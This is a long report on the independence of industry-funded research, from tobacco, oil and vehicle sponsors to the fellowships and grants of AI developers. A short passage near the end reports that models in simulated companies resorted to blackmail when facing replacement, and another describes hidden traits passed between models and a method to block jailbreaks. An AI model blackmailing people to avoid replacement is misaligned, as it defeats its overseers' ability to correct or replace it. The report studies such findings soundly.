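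The GAO's findings were mostly favourable. Officials from both the EPA and industry considered the research credible and objective, and each federal dollar bought two dollars' worth of research. But the EPA rated only "at least 44 percent" of the work as highly relevant to current policy, and the GAO suggested more open dialogue between the EPA and the institute to produce more relevant projects. Following that advice would make the research more useful but also give the EPA, a sponsor, more influence over the agenda.

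Influence over the agenda is hard to detect because the review committee can comment only on studies that exist. However, the choice of topics does not suggest that industry has captured the plan. Greenbaum describes three teams that examined the effects of very low levels of pollution in 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels would support tighter limits. Another study, published in 2025, found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against congestion had done little. Both projects gave researchers a chance to strengthen the case for regulating the sponsors' products.

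Another criticism is that a permanent research programme gives opponents of a rule a reason to call for delay. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a second report from 1986, examined the EPA's work in general. It found that the agency sometimes delayed limits until research was complete, and that the new results could then require more reviews and public comment, causing further delays. The Six Cities reanalysis did not delay the EPA's 1997 limits, because the agency set them without waiting for it. The institute timed the work to inform the next round of decisions, due in 2002.

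The reanalysis did not end the argument over the data. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News opinion column, used details from the report to attack the American Cancer Society study, including an odd result in which healthy participants appeared twice as likely to die early as those already ill. Opponents can always use an institute's caveats this way, but leaving them out would have been worse, because the institute's influence depends on both sides believing that it reports everything.

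### HEI Energy

The institute has applied the same structure to oil and gas. HEI Energy, a programme funded jointly by government and industry, studies what people living near wells are exposed to. It has its own research and review committees, and its sponsors face the same limits. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, are among the parent institute's supporters.

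The programme's first reports contained good and bad news for the oil industry. A team working in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around its study sites. In some areas of Pennsylvania, researchers found small increases in barium and strontium in water, which they linked to leaks or spills. But a Colorado team found that the state's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helped limit exposures that would raise health concerns.

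All of these studies measured exposure rather than illness. This order is sensible because researchers need to know what people breathe and drink before they can connect it with disease, but it leaves the question most likely to hurt the sponsors until last. In a 2025 notice reproduced in Sweetspot's *Research Partnership*, the EPA said it planned to give the institute another energy contract worth up to $15 million over five years. The planned work includes health studies, so the programme may face a harder test of its independence.

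### The EPA's money since 2025

Greenbaum told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012) that the institute had "joint and balanced funding" from the EPA and industry. That balance has since weakened in the original air pollution programme. The EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and the same amount for the five years to March 2025, according to its *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The next grant began in September 2025, after a five-month gap, and is worth $15 million over five years, a cut of 40% before inflation.

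| Income, years to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Total, including other sources | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The gap explains part of the fall in the first row, because the old grant ended three months before the end of the financial year. The new grant averages $3 million a year. If industry keeps paying about $5.25 million a year, the EPA will supply a little over a third of the two sponsors' combined funding, excluding energy contracts.

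The EPA's total payments, including the energy contracts, rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million. The agency had therefore shifted its support towards energy research rather than withdrawn it, though contract income also depends on when the work takes place.

The institute has little protection against a further cut. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million two years later, and donors had restricted the use of $3.8 million of that. The unrestricted $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending.

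The EPA's priorities have also changed. The agency has moved to eliminate its Office of Research and Development, which had managed the earlier partnership. The National Environmental Health Association (2026) argued that the agency needs that office's long-term research to meet its legal duty to use the best available science. The 2025 grant came from the Office of Air and Radiation instead. HigherGov lists "Restore American Energy Dominance" and "Protecting and Bringing Back American Auto Jobs" among the grant's goals. Such labels may not affect which studies are chosen, but they show how an official can justify the grant to the current administration.

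The EPA decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). Research on how many deaths a pollutant causes is less useful to a regulator that does not count the economic value of preventing them.

More cuts are possible. The president asked Congress to cut the EPA's whole budget by 52.4%, to $4.2 billion, for the 2027 financial year (Hill Heat, *Budget Hearing*, 2026). Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill* reports that Congress kept the agency's budget largely intact the year before, despite a similar request. HigherGov also records the full $15 million grant as obligated, so the agency has formally committed the money. A smaller budget in a later year should not automatically cancel the grant,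 although agencies can terminate grants.

Joint funding protects the institute mainly because its two sponsors usually want different answers. A regulator that wants evidence for stricter limits and a manufacturer that opposes such limits each have a reason to stop the other from interfering. If the government also wants weaker limits, neither has that reason, and the institute has to rely on its committees and publication rules. Other funds that depend on a government face the same risk, including the Alignment Project, a British fund for AI safety research. At the institute, the problem would show first in board appointments, because a government and an industry with the same aims could agree on directors who shared them.

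There was no clear sign of this by late 2026. The Health Effects Institute was preparing to recruit student researchers for the following summer, according to its page *HEI's Summer Fellowship Program* (2022, updated September 2026). It had also issued a call for studies of how well strategies to reduce traffic emissions work in the United States.

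## Other industry-funded research bodies, from tobacco to oil spills

The cigarette companies' research committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, funded science until 1999. Like the Health Effects Institute, it had expert reviewers and university grantees. These helped make the institute credible, but the tobacco committee still became part of a fraud.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

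Much of what is known about the council's routine comes from Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, who testified for the companies in the government's racketeering case. His testimony, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, describes how scientists at universities and hospitals applied for grants and a Scientific Advisory Board of outside researchers ranked the applications. The scientific director made the final choice and, McAllister said, followed the board's advice very closely.

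The industry's organisers chose the first advisory board in 1954, and its members unanimously picked Clarence Cook Little as scientific director. Little was a famous cancer geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society and helped create the National Cancer Institute.

The council spent about $317 million on research, not adjusted for inflation. More than $300 million of that went to 1,335 grants, averaging roughly $225,000 each, for about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. The work led to at least 6,400 publications, most of them in peer-reviewed journals. *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* were among the journals that appeared most often in the council's 1995 list. The council sent its annual reports to the dean and library of every American medical school.

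SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on a campaigning wiki, quotes the council's promise that grantees would have "complete scientific freedom". The page argues that the council didn't need to interfere because it picked scientists who were friendly to the industry and dependent on its grants. That may be true of some, but it is unlikely to describe 1,200 people whose papers passed review at the leading journals. The choice of subject probably mattered more. Much of the work was on the basic biology of disease, and critics complained that it had little to do with smoking.

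A 1968 meeting helps to explain how this could happen without anyone rejecting good proposals. An official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, told the cigarette companies there that the agency received few proposals that were "right on target" in smoking and health. The official had found it more effective to choose a qualified scientist and negotiate a contract for the specific study. A funder that waits for applications will therefore tend to get research on other subjects, however fairly it ranks the applications. The council spent about 95% of its money on research that applicants had proposed.

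The council did sign about 30 research contracts between 1970 and the early 1980s, worth some $15 million. Around $12 million of that went to one laboratory, MAI, for work that included large experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. These experiments came much closer to the question the companies had promised to investigate. In 1977 a tobacco executive named Heimann complained that contract research "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". His worry may have been sincere, since a contract gives the funder more control than a grant. But without contracts the council would have done even less to test cigarettes.

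### Special projects

From 1966 to 1990 the council also handled the money for what it called special projects, which the companies' lawyers had a large part in choosing. The Department of Justice (2003) alleged before the trial that lawyers recommended which projects to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) discussed the projects under a heading on research "Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers".

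In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit summarised trial evidence that tobacco companies funded research projects to produce favourable results and witnesses, both for lawsuits and to support the industry's public statements. Katyal and colleagues add that the companies regularly cited scientists they paid through the council and through separate lawyers' accounts as if they were disinterested, without disclosing the funding.

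The totals in the council's annual reports left out the special projects. A medical school dean who read every report would have seen a long list of respectable grants but could not have told from the totals how much the companies were spending on research for their lawyers.

Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise, an organised and continuing scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and that they had suppressed research. She barred the manufacturers from re-creating the council but made no order against the council itself, which had dissolved in 1998 and existed only to wind up its affairs. In 2009 the appeal court upheld most of the ruling and sent the case back for the council to be dismissed as a defendant.

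The fraud lay mainly in what the companies told the public. The ordinary grants could fund good science and still help them deceive people, because the grants made their claim that the question was still open look sincere.

### What an outsider could have noticed

The selection process looked sound because scientists ranked the applications. Publication also looked sound, since the funded research produced thousands of papers. Access seemed sound too, because a biochemist can study proteins without any help from a cigarette company.

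The weakness was in the council's governance. After it became a corporation in 1971, its board of directors consisted of company representatives, for many years two from each cigarette manufacturer. They set the budget every year, and their companies paid it. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. These facts could be found without leaked documents, and they were enough to grade the council "dependent" on the money criterion.

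In 1978 the directors authorised the council's lawyers to make sure that its projects stayed within its legally permitted activities. For several years afterwards, lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the grant applications. McAllister described this as legal advice and said it was the only exception to the directors' practice of staying out of grant decisions. But a company's lawyer who reads an application can also see whether the study might hurt the company in court.

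The special projects were harder to detect. An outsider could have asked for a list of everything the council paid for and compared it with the accounts, but the council could have refused. The full story emerged only because lawsuits forced the industry to open its files. The council alone put more than 1.6 million pages online.

The companies also set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to handle second-hand smoke. According to the D.C. Circuit, they considered the subject sensitive partly because their own research might produce unfavourable results. The 1998 settlement between the companies and the states ended the center too, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

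### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017, Philip Morris International pledged $960 million over 12 years to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, who had worked on the international tobacco control treaty at the World Health Organization. His appointment gave the foundation a leader whom its critics had once respected, as Clarence Cook Little's 1954 appointment as scientific director had done for the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

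The reception was much colder this time. The WHO said within weeks that it would not work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health announced that they would refuse its money. The critics objected to the funder and its history. Few of them had any evidence of interference in a study, because there were hardly any studies yet.

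The foundation's defenders reasonably argued that smokers who switch completely to a product that burns no tobacco probably reduce their risk, and that somebody has to study how to help them switch. But Philip Morris International sells such products, and its funding depended on the foundation sharing the company's goals. A foundation funded on those terms could choose every grantee itself and still produce mostly research on switching.

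The 12-year pledge also ended early. The company reduced the payments in 2020, then made a final grant and ended the agreement in 2023. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking the following year.

### The National Football League's gift

In 2012 the National Football League promised $30 million for brain research to a charity that raises private money for the NIH. The league called the gift unrestricted, and the NIH would select studies through its usual peer review. The stated terms were close to what scientists had urged the cigarette companies to do in 1953.

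The trouble began when reviewers favoured a proposal led by Robert Stern of Boston University. Stern wanted to find ways to diagnose living people with chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Doctors could confirm it only after death, so a test might have shown how many current and former players had it. The study would cost about $16 million over seven years.

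League representatives objected that Stern, who had criticised the league's legal settlement with former players, was biased. One of the league's senior medical advisers had also applied for the same money. In December 2015 the NIH announced that it would pay for the study itself. ESPN reported that the league had refused to fund it and held a veto over projects, which the league denied.

Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice. The league rejected their report. Whatever the contract allowed, the league's money did not pay for a study that the reviewers had ranked highly. The arrangement expired in 2017 with about half of the $30 million unspent.

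In this case the peer review decision stood, and the unwelcome study went ahead because the NIH had billions of dollars of its own. A small institute in the same position would probably have had to drop the study or find a scientist more acceptable to the funder.

### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

On 24 May 2010, while oil was still leaking from its well in the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised $500 million over ten years for research into the spill's effects. The programme, known as GoMRI, began with a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. According to *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the programme, GoMRI's central premise was that neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states would influence which research received money or what researchers published.

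BP began distributing the money before the rules existed. BP (2010) lists early grants worth $40 million, including $10 million each to the NIH and the Florida Institute of Oceanography. BP had distributed about $50 million, a tenth of the total, by the time it signed a contract in March 2011 with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, which represents the five Gulf states.

The contract covered the other $450 million. Its text, as annotated by GoMRI (2015), left BP with more power than the premise suggests. A research board of 20 people chose the projects. BP appointed ten of them and could remove any of the ten at any time without giving a reason. The Alliance had the same rights over the other ten. Members needed recognised research credentials and could not be BP employees or political appointees.

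The board tried to decide by consensus. If it could not agree, a decision needed two-thirds of the members, or 14 of 20. BP's ten appointees could never approve a project alone, but any seven of them could block one. A deadlock would have given BP more control over the money. Any money the board failed to award dropped out of that year's budget, and BP could then add it to a later year's budget or, after consulting the board, find another way to spend it on the programme's goals.

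BP also had a say in the agenda. The contract named five themes:

- how oil and dispersants spread
- how they break down
- what they do to the environment
- how to improve the technology for dealing with spills
- how spills affect public health

The board could change the themes only with BP's agreement. According to the summary in GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement*, BP and the Alliance jointly approved the content of each call for proposals. These powers were less dangerous than they sound, because the original themes already included the subjects most likely to embarrass BP.

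The contract allowed researchers to publish without approval from BP or the Alliance, apart from exceptions in an intellectual property policy. The board selected projects using the National Science Foundation's peer review methods.

Researchers used this freedom. BP had relied heavily on chemical dispersants to break up the oil, and in 2015 a team from a GoMRI-funded consortium reported that dispersants can suppress the microbes that consume oil. BP also had a lot to lose from research on environmental damage, because it was then facing federal and state claims that it eventually settled for about $20.8 billion.

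### Levies as an alternative to pledges

In April 2025, Britain introduced a compulsory levy on licensed gambling operators, who had previously chosen how much to give towards research, prevention and treatment. They had to give something, but the government reported that some gave as little as £1 a year. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned both research and treatment. Critics had long doubted that a charity with industry donors could be independent.

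In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they left it unused for almost twenty years. The threat of a levy probably encouraged operators to donate, but the donations also let the industry argue that a levy was unnecessary. Tobacco companies had used voluntary agreements in the same way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how the companies quietly got around agreements they had signed, and how their programmes to prevent youth smoking had no effect or even increased it.

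The British gambling levy takes between 0.1% and 1.1% of what an operator keeps after paying out winnings, and online companies pay the top rate. A fifth of the money goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science. The government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, so research would receive about £18 million to £20 million.

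The law requires gambling operators to pay the levy, so they cannot reduce their payments when they dislike a finding. The levy also stops companies from leaving the cost to more generous competitors. However, it moves control to the government, which collects gambling taxes and has its own interest in the industry's success. Levy income also rises and falls with gambling revenue, so a campaign that persuaded people to gamble much less would shrink the research budget.

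A levy does not give researchers access to industry data. Gambling operators hold detailed records of who bets, when and how much, and paying the levy does not oblige them to share these records with a university. The same would be true of a levy on AI developers.

Courts can compel payment too. The National Academies' *Who We Are* describes the Gulf Research Program, which received a 30-year endowment of $500 million from the criminal settlements of companies involved in the Gulf spill. This money is separate from GoMRI's $500 million. An endowment is harder for the payer to influence than a levy because the payer has already handed over the money, but a court can order one only after the harm is done.

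Compulsory funding also gives no evidence of the payer's good faith, though regulators who mainly want the research done may consider this a minor drawback.

### The five compared

The table grades each arrangement on its documents and known terms. For the levy, "independent" means independent of gambling companies.

| Control point | Council for Tobacco Research | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Football league's gift | GoMRI | British gambling levy |
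|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Dependent: companies set the budget each year | Dependent: one company paid, on conditions | Independent: the NIH could pay for the study itself | Dependent: BP paid for everything, though for a fixed ten years | Independent: operators must pay by law |
| **Agenda** | Partial for grants, dependent for special projects | Partial: conditions set the broad goals | Partial: the gift was for brain research | Partial: BP could block new themes | Independent |
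| **Selection** | Partial for grants, dependent for special projects | Partial: the foundation chose, within those goals | Partial: the NIH ranked proposals, but the league did not fund the winner | Partial: BP appointed half the board | Independent |
| **Access** | Independent for most studies | Independent for most studies | Independent for most studies | Independent for most studies | Dependent for studies that need operators' records |
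| **Publication** | Independent for grants, unknown for special projects | Independent on paper | Independent | Independent, with narrow exceptions | Independent |
| **Careers** | Unknown | Unknown | Dependent for applicants who advised the league | Unknown | Unknown |

The council's ordinary grants and GoMRI get the same grade in every row, even though the grants served a fraud and GoMRI published research that its sponsor disliked. The six questions are therefore not enough when an assessor applies them only to the programme that a company advertises.

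The tobacco companies had a second route for research money, which their lawyers controlled, whereas after 2011 all of GoMRI's research money went to projects its board had approved. An assessor should therefore ask what other research on the same hazard the company pays for, including work its lawyers commission, and who decides on it.

The two programmes also differed in who controlled them. Tobacco executives ran the council's board of directors and set the council's annual budget. GoMRI's board consisted of scientists, half of them appointed by states that wanted to know how badly the spill had hurt them. BP could only block decisions, and it had agreed to the total funding in advance. The Health Effects Institute has a similar balance between vehicle makers and the EPA.

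Nearly all of these cases included expert review, so its presence does little to distinguish the successes from the failures. Review protects the quality of the research a programme funds, but a sponsor can accept it in principle and still object after learning who has won, as the league did with its gift. A contract can prevent this by requiring the sponsor to hand over the money before the reviewers choose, or to pay for whatever they select.

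GoMRI was also an easier case than most. The spill was a single past event, and BP's main exposure was to damages, which it had largely settled halfway through the programme. After that, bad news about the Gulf cost it much less. A cigarette company that admitted the harms of smoking would have lost customers every year, and an AI developer whose current model turned out to be dangerous would be closer to the cigarette company's position than to BP's. The British levy applies to an industry with continuing sales to protect, but it is too new to have much of a record.

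## Fellowships and direct grants from AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a fellowship that pays outsiders to do AI safety research full time for several months, with the company's researchers as mentors. OpenAI also gives grants to people who work elsewhere, and both companies offer researchers free use of their models. The company picks the recipients in every scheme, so none of the support is arm's-length, but the schemes differ in how much else the company controls.

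### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship programme in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now runs several four-month cohorts a year, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. The programme began with safety research. According to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), fellows can now also work on security, computing systems, economics and policy, or reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs.

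In a listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a four-month fellowship, or about 17 weeks, each fellow gets roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, for a total of $125,000. Anthropic has raised the stipend to $4,615 a week for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, which would bring the total to about $138,000 if the computing budget stays the same. Neither total includes the mentors' time.

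At $125,000 each, 200 fellows would have cost Anthropic about $25 million in less than two years, similar to the Health Effects Institute's income of about $26 million over its last two financial years.

Anthropic strongly influences what its fellows study. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor, but the project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. In a listing for the economics stream, Anthropic (2026) asked for people who could "take direction and contribute to team priorities" without needing to pursue their own agenda. It also wanted people who were good at writing up null or unexpected results, which is encouraging but does not give fellows a right to publish such results.

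Fellows mostly use public APIs and open models. Because anyone can download an open model, a fellow who studies one could continue without Anthropic's permission, but would need someone else to pay for the computing.

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, privacy, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a set of tests. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff.

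Scholars World, a scholarship site, reposted application details with the same stipend as Anthropic's 2026 listing and up to about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 21 weeks, a fellow could receive roughly $150,000 in stipend and computing combined.

OpenAI does not give its fellows access to internal systems, so they cannot study a model's inner workings or how often a fault affects real users. The restriction protects trade secrets and customers' data, and also keeps fellows from seeing much of the evidence that could embarrass the company.

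OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) draws attention to the timing, which is weak evidence about motive. A company can choose when to announce a fellowship, but it cannot arrange mentors, a host and an application process in a few hours. The article also overstates the fellows' independence when it describes them as working at arm's length from OpenAI, since OpenAI chooses them and its staff supervise them.

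Both companies use Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, to host fellows. Constellation also manages applications and interviews for Anthropic, but neither company has announced that Constellation makes the final choice. Constellation pays $8,400 a month on a fellowship of its own, which has about the same computing budget. The developers pay $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. A researcher offered both kinds of fellowship would have to give up about $8,300 a month to avoid the conflict of interest.

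### Direct grants

OpenAI's earlier grants gave researchers more independence. In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme offering grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI listed the research directions that interested it most, such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But university grantees could keep their jobs and supervisors, and did not have to want to work for OpenAI.

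The programme belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, before any of the one-year student fellowships could have finished. A grant agreement can secure payment more easily than a company's continued interest in the results. Grantees may still have received all their money, but they lost the group at OpenAI that had asked for their work.

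The 2023 terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity grants let the company reject any proposal and end a grant over a risk of liability. Applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals but must tell OpenAI about related research and other funding. If OpenAI harms a grantee, it owes at most the value of the grant or $50, whichever is greater. A team that had put a year of its own staff time into a project could therefore recover little of that cost if OpenAI ended the grant.

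OpenAI also funds policy research. In August 2026 it gave 14 projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The recipients included the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. Each project received an average of about $71,000 in cash, a small amount for an established think tank to lose.

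The choice of subject raises more doubt than the amount of money. OpenAI asked for proposals in its own policy document, and the projects are about helping people adapt to AI, for example through a new benefits system. Governments need such ideas, but researchers who study how society should adjust to a product tend to assume the product will arrive. A think tank that wanted to study whether OpenAI should release its models more slowly would have been a poor fit for the call.

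### Free credits and usage rules

Researchers who only want to run experiments on a company's models can apply for free credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, about two days of a fellow's computing budget, through its Researcher Access Program. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI does not renew them. But applicants can propose any question, and OpenAI's suggested topics include how people could misuse its models.

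Anthropic gives credits for safety research, but only for models that are already public. The rules of its separate programme for other sciences let Anthropic choose the winners at its sole discretion.

Free credits do not exempt researchers from the rules that apply to customers. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, because testing whether a model will help with a crime requires asking it to. Anthropic tells recipients of its science credits that its enforcement team will act if too many of their prompts break the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company limit or end access if it only suspects a violation, though customers in a few fields, including cybersecurity, can apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre, where the company reviews its own decision.

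OpenAI's access programme also refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy, so it appears to be an exception to Adan and colleagues' finding that no commercial access programme published its rules on publication.

### Grades on the six control points

| Control point | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI cybersecurity grants (2023 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Dependent: full-time stipend from one company | Dependent: full-time stipend from one company | Unknown: depends on the grantee's other income |
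| **Agenda** | Dependent: mentors propose the projects | Partial: OpenAI sets priority areas, and mentors advise | Partial: OpenAI sets the field, and applicants propose projects |
| **Selection** | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| **Access** | Dependent for Anthropic's models and computing money | Dependent for OpenAI's models and computing money | Dependent: OpenAI can change the terms at any time |
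| **Publication** | Unknown: papers are the goal, but the right to publish is unclear | Unknown, for the same reason | Partial: no review of papers, but limits on using OpenAI's name |
| **Careers** | Dependent: Anthropic seeks fellows who would like a job there | Unknown: the first cohort has not finished | Unknown |

Anthropic's agenda grade is debatable. Fellows choose among several pitches and help shape the one they pick, so some probably have as much freedom as a doctoral student. The grade is still "dependent" because the company's staff propose the initial questions.

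The most important unknown is how much control the companies have over what their fellows publish. Both clearly want papers, but neither has publicly promised to let fellows publish against its wishes or to limit how long it can review a draft. Either company could answer these questions by posting the agreement its fellows sign.

The mentors make this harder to judge because they often become co-authors. Independence usually depends on whether anyone outside the research team can delay a paper, but here the company's employees are on the team. Company scientists usually need approval to publish, so a paper with an Anthropic co-author may need it too, even if the fellow's own agreement does not mention it. A mentor can also object to a sentence or ask for one more experiment, which is very hard to distinguish from interference because good supervisors routinely do the same.

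### Unwelcome findings by fellows

Fellows at Anthropic have published results that make AI models look bad, including Anthropic's own. In one project, they put 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

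In another project, researchers found an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. A developer that trains new models on the output of its old ones therefore can't rely on removing text that looks bad to keep these tendencies from spreading.

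Anthropic deserves credit for publicising this work. But the findings hurt it much less than the Six Cities reanalysis hurt the makers of diesel engines. The blackmail result also applied to its competitors, so it gave customers little reason to switch, and it supported Anthropic's long-standing public argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic's model was less safe than a rival's, or that a safeguard it had relied on to release a model did not work.

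Some of the fellows' work has helped Anthropic sell its models. One fellow developed a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic made the method a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models. This probably made the models safer, but a company would pay for this sort of project without any research pledge.

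Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in an early cohort produced papers, and that over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship. If the second figure is close to 65%, about 70 of the 200 fellows have published nothing from their fellowship. They may have run out of time in four months, had experiments fail, or still be writing. But outsiders cannot tell whether any of their projects produced something Anthropic disliked. The Health Effects Institute avoids this doubt by requiring its researchers to report every analysis. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by listing every project that fellows start and how each one ended.

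### Delay, veto and withdrawn access

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which Anthropic or OpenAI blocked or delayed a fellow's or grantee's paper, or withdrew the researcher's access, because of the paper's findings. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't interfere with its fellows' research, since more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship and any of them could have complained. There is almost no such evidence for OpenAI's fellowship, because its first cohort is still at work.

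How much the fellows' silence counts as evidence depends on how likely they would be to speak up. Suppose Anthropic had blocked work by two of the 200 fellows, and each had a one-in-five chance of saying so in public. The chance that neither did would be 0.8², or 64%. If the company had blocked ten fellows' work, the chance of silence would be about 11%. So the silence is fairly good evidence against frequent interference but poor evidence against the occasional suppressed paper. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and it may be too high for people who want a job or a reference from the company.

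The nearest documented disputes involve OpenAI's employees. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* summarises a *Wired* report that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects, such as how many jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team reportedly left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was practically working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. *Wired* relied on four anonymous sources. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

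Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish.

Companies have more power over employees than over fellows, so these disputes do not show that OpenAI would treat a fellow the same way. They do suggest that trouble would come from results about present harms that voters care about, since the alleged reluctance concerned job losses caused by the company's product rather than the behaviour of future models.

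Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their findings. In 2026, the US government issued a directive about foreign nationals' access three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply in any other way. A promise of continued access from Anthropic would not have protected a researcher mid-experiment.

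### Training and recruitment

Supporters of the fellowships can fairly object that independence is the wrong standard. Anthropic set up its programme because it thought that AI safety needed many more researchers and that capable engineers did not know how to enter the field. In the previous year, its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which appeared at leading conferences. Beginners learn much faster alongside experienced researchers, and many of the people who know how to study frontier models work for the companies that build them. An independent panel that chose the fellows would therefore have difficulty finding them mentors.

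The results are also useful to people with no connection to Anthropic. Fellows helped build and release free software that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer, and even Anthropic's critics can use it on any supported model.

This is a good defence of a training scheme, so it works better for Anthropic, which describes its programme mainly as a way to develop talent and speed up research, than for OpenAI, which advertised its fellowship as support for "independent safety and alignment research". OpenAI invited scrutiny by using the word "independent", and its arrangement does not justify the description.

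The main objection to treating the fellows as outsiders is that many of them go on to work for the sponsor. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company full time, which would be about 70 people if the rate held for all 200. Anthropic put the share of fellows who received job offers at over 40% in one 2026 listing and 25–50% in another. The listings also describe a good candidate as someone who would be interested in a full-time role there, which might deter people determined to stay independent.

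A fellow therefore has perhaps a one-in-three chance of being hired by the company, and strong performance on the project improves that chance. The company is likely to decide at about the time the fellow is writing up the results. The prospect of a job can affect which experiment a fellow runs in the last month, even if nobody makes a threat. Anthropic may well prefer candidates who find serious flaws, and its choice of projects suggests that it often does, but a fellow cannot be sure that this preference extends to flaws that would drive away customers.

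Competition between developers somewhat reduces the pressure on researchers not to upset their funders. Jan Leike and Collin Burns helped create OpenAI's Superalignment grants and later appeared on Anthropic's list of mentors. A researcher whose finding upsets one company can hope to be hired by another, unless the finding would upset them all.

The hiring figures also make the fellowship less informative about Anthropic's motives. At $125,000 per fellow and a 35% hiring rate, the company spends about $360,000 per recruit and sees each one work for four months before hiring them. Rumage notes that AI companies have offered some top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company with no interest in unwelcome findings could therefore still consider the fellowship good value. Giving the same money to a fund that someone else controls, as OpenAI has partly done with its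 grant to Britain's Alignment Project, is much stronger evidence of such an interest.

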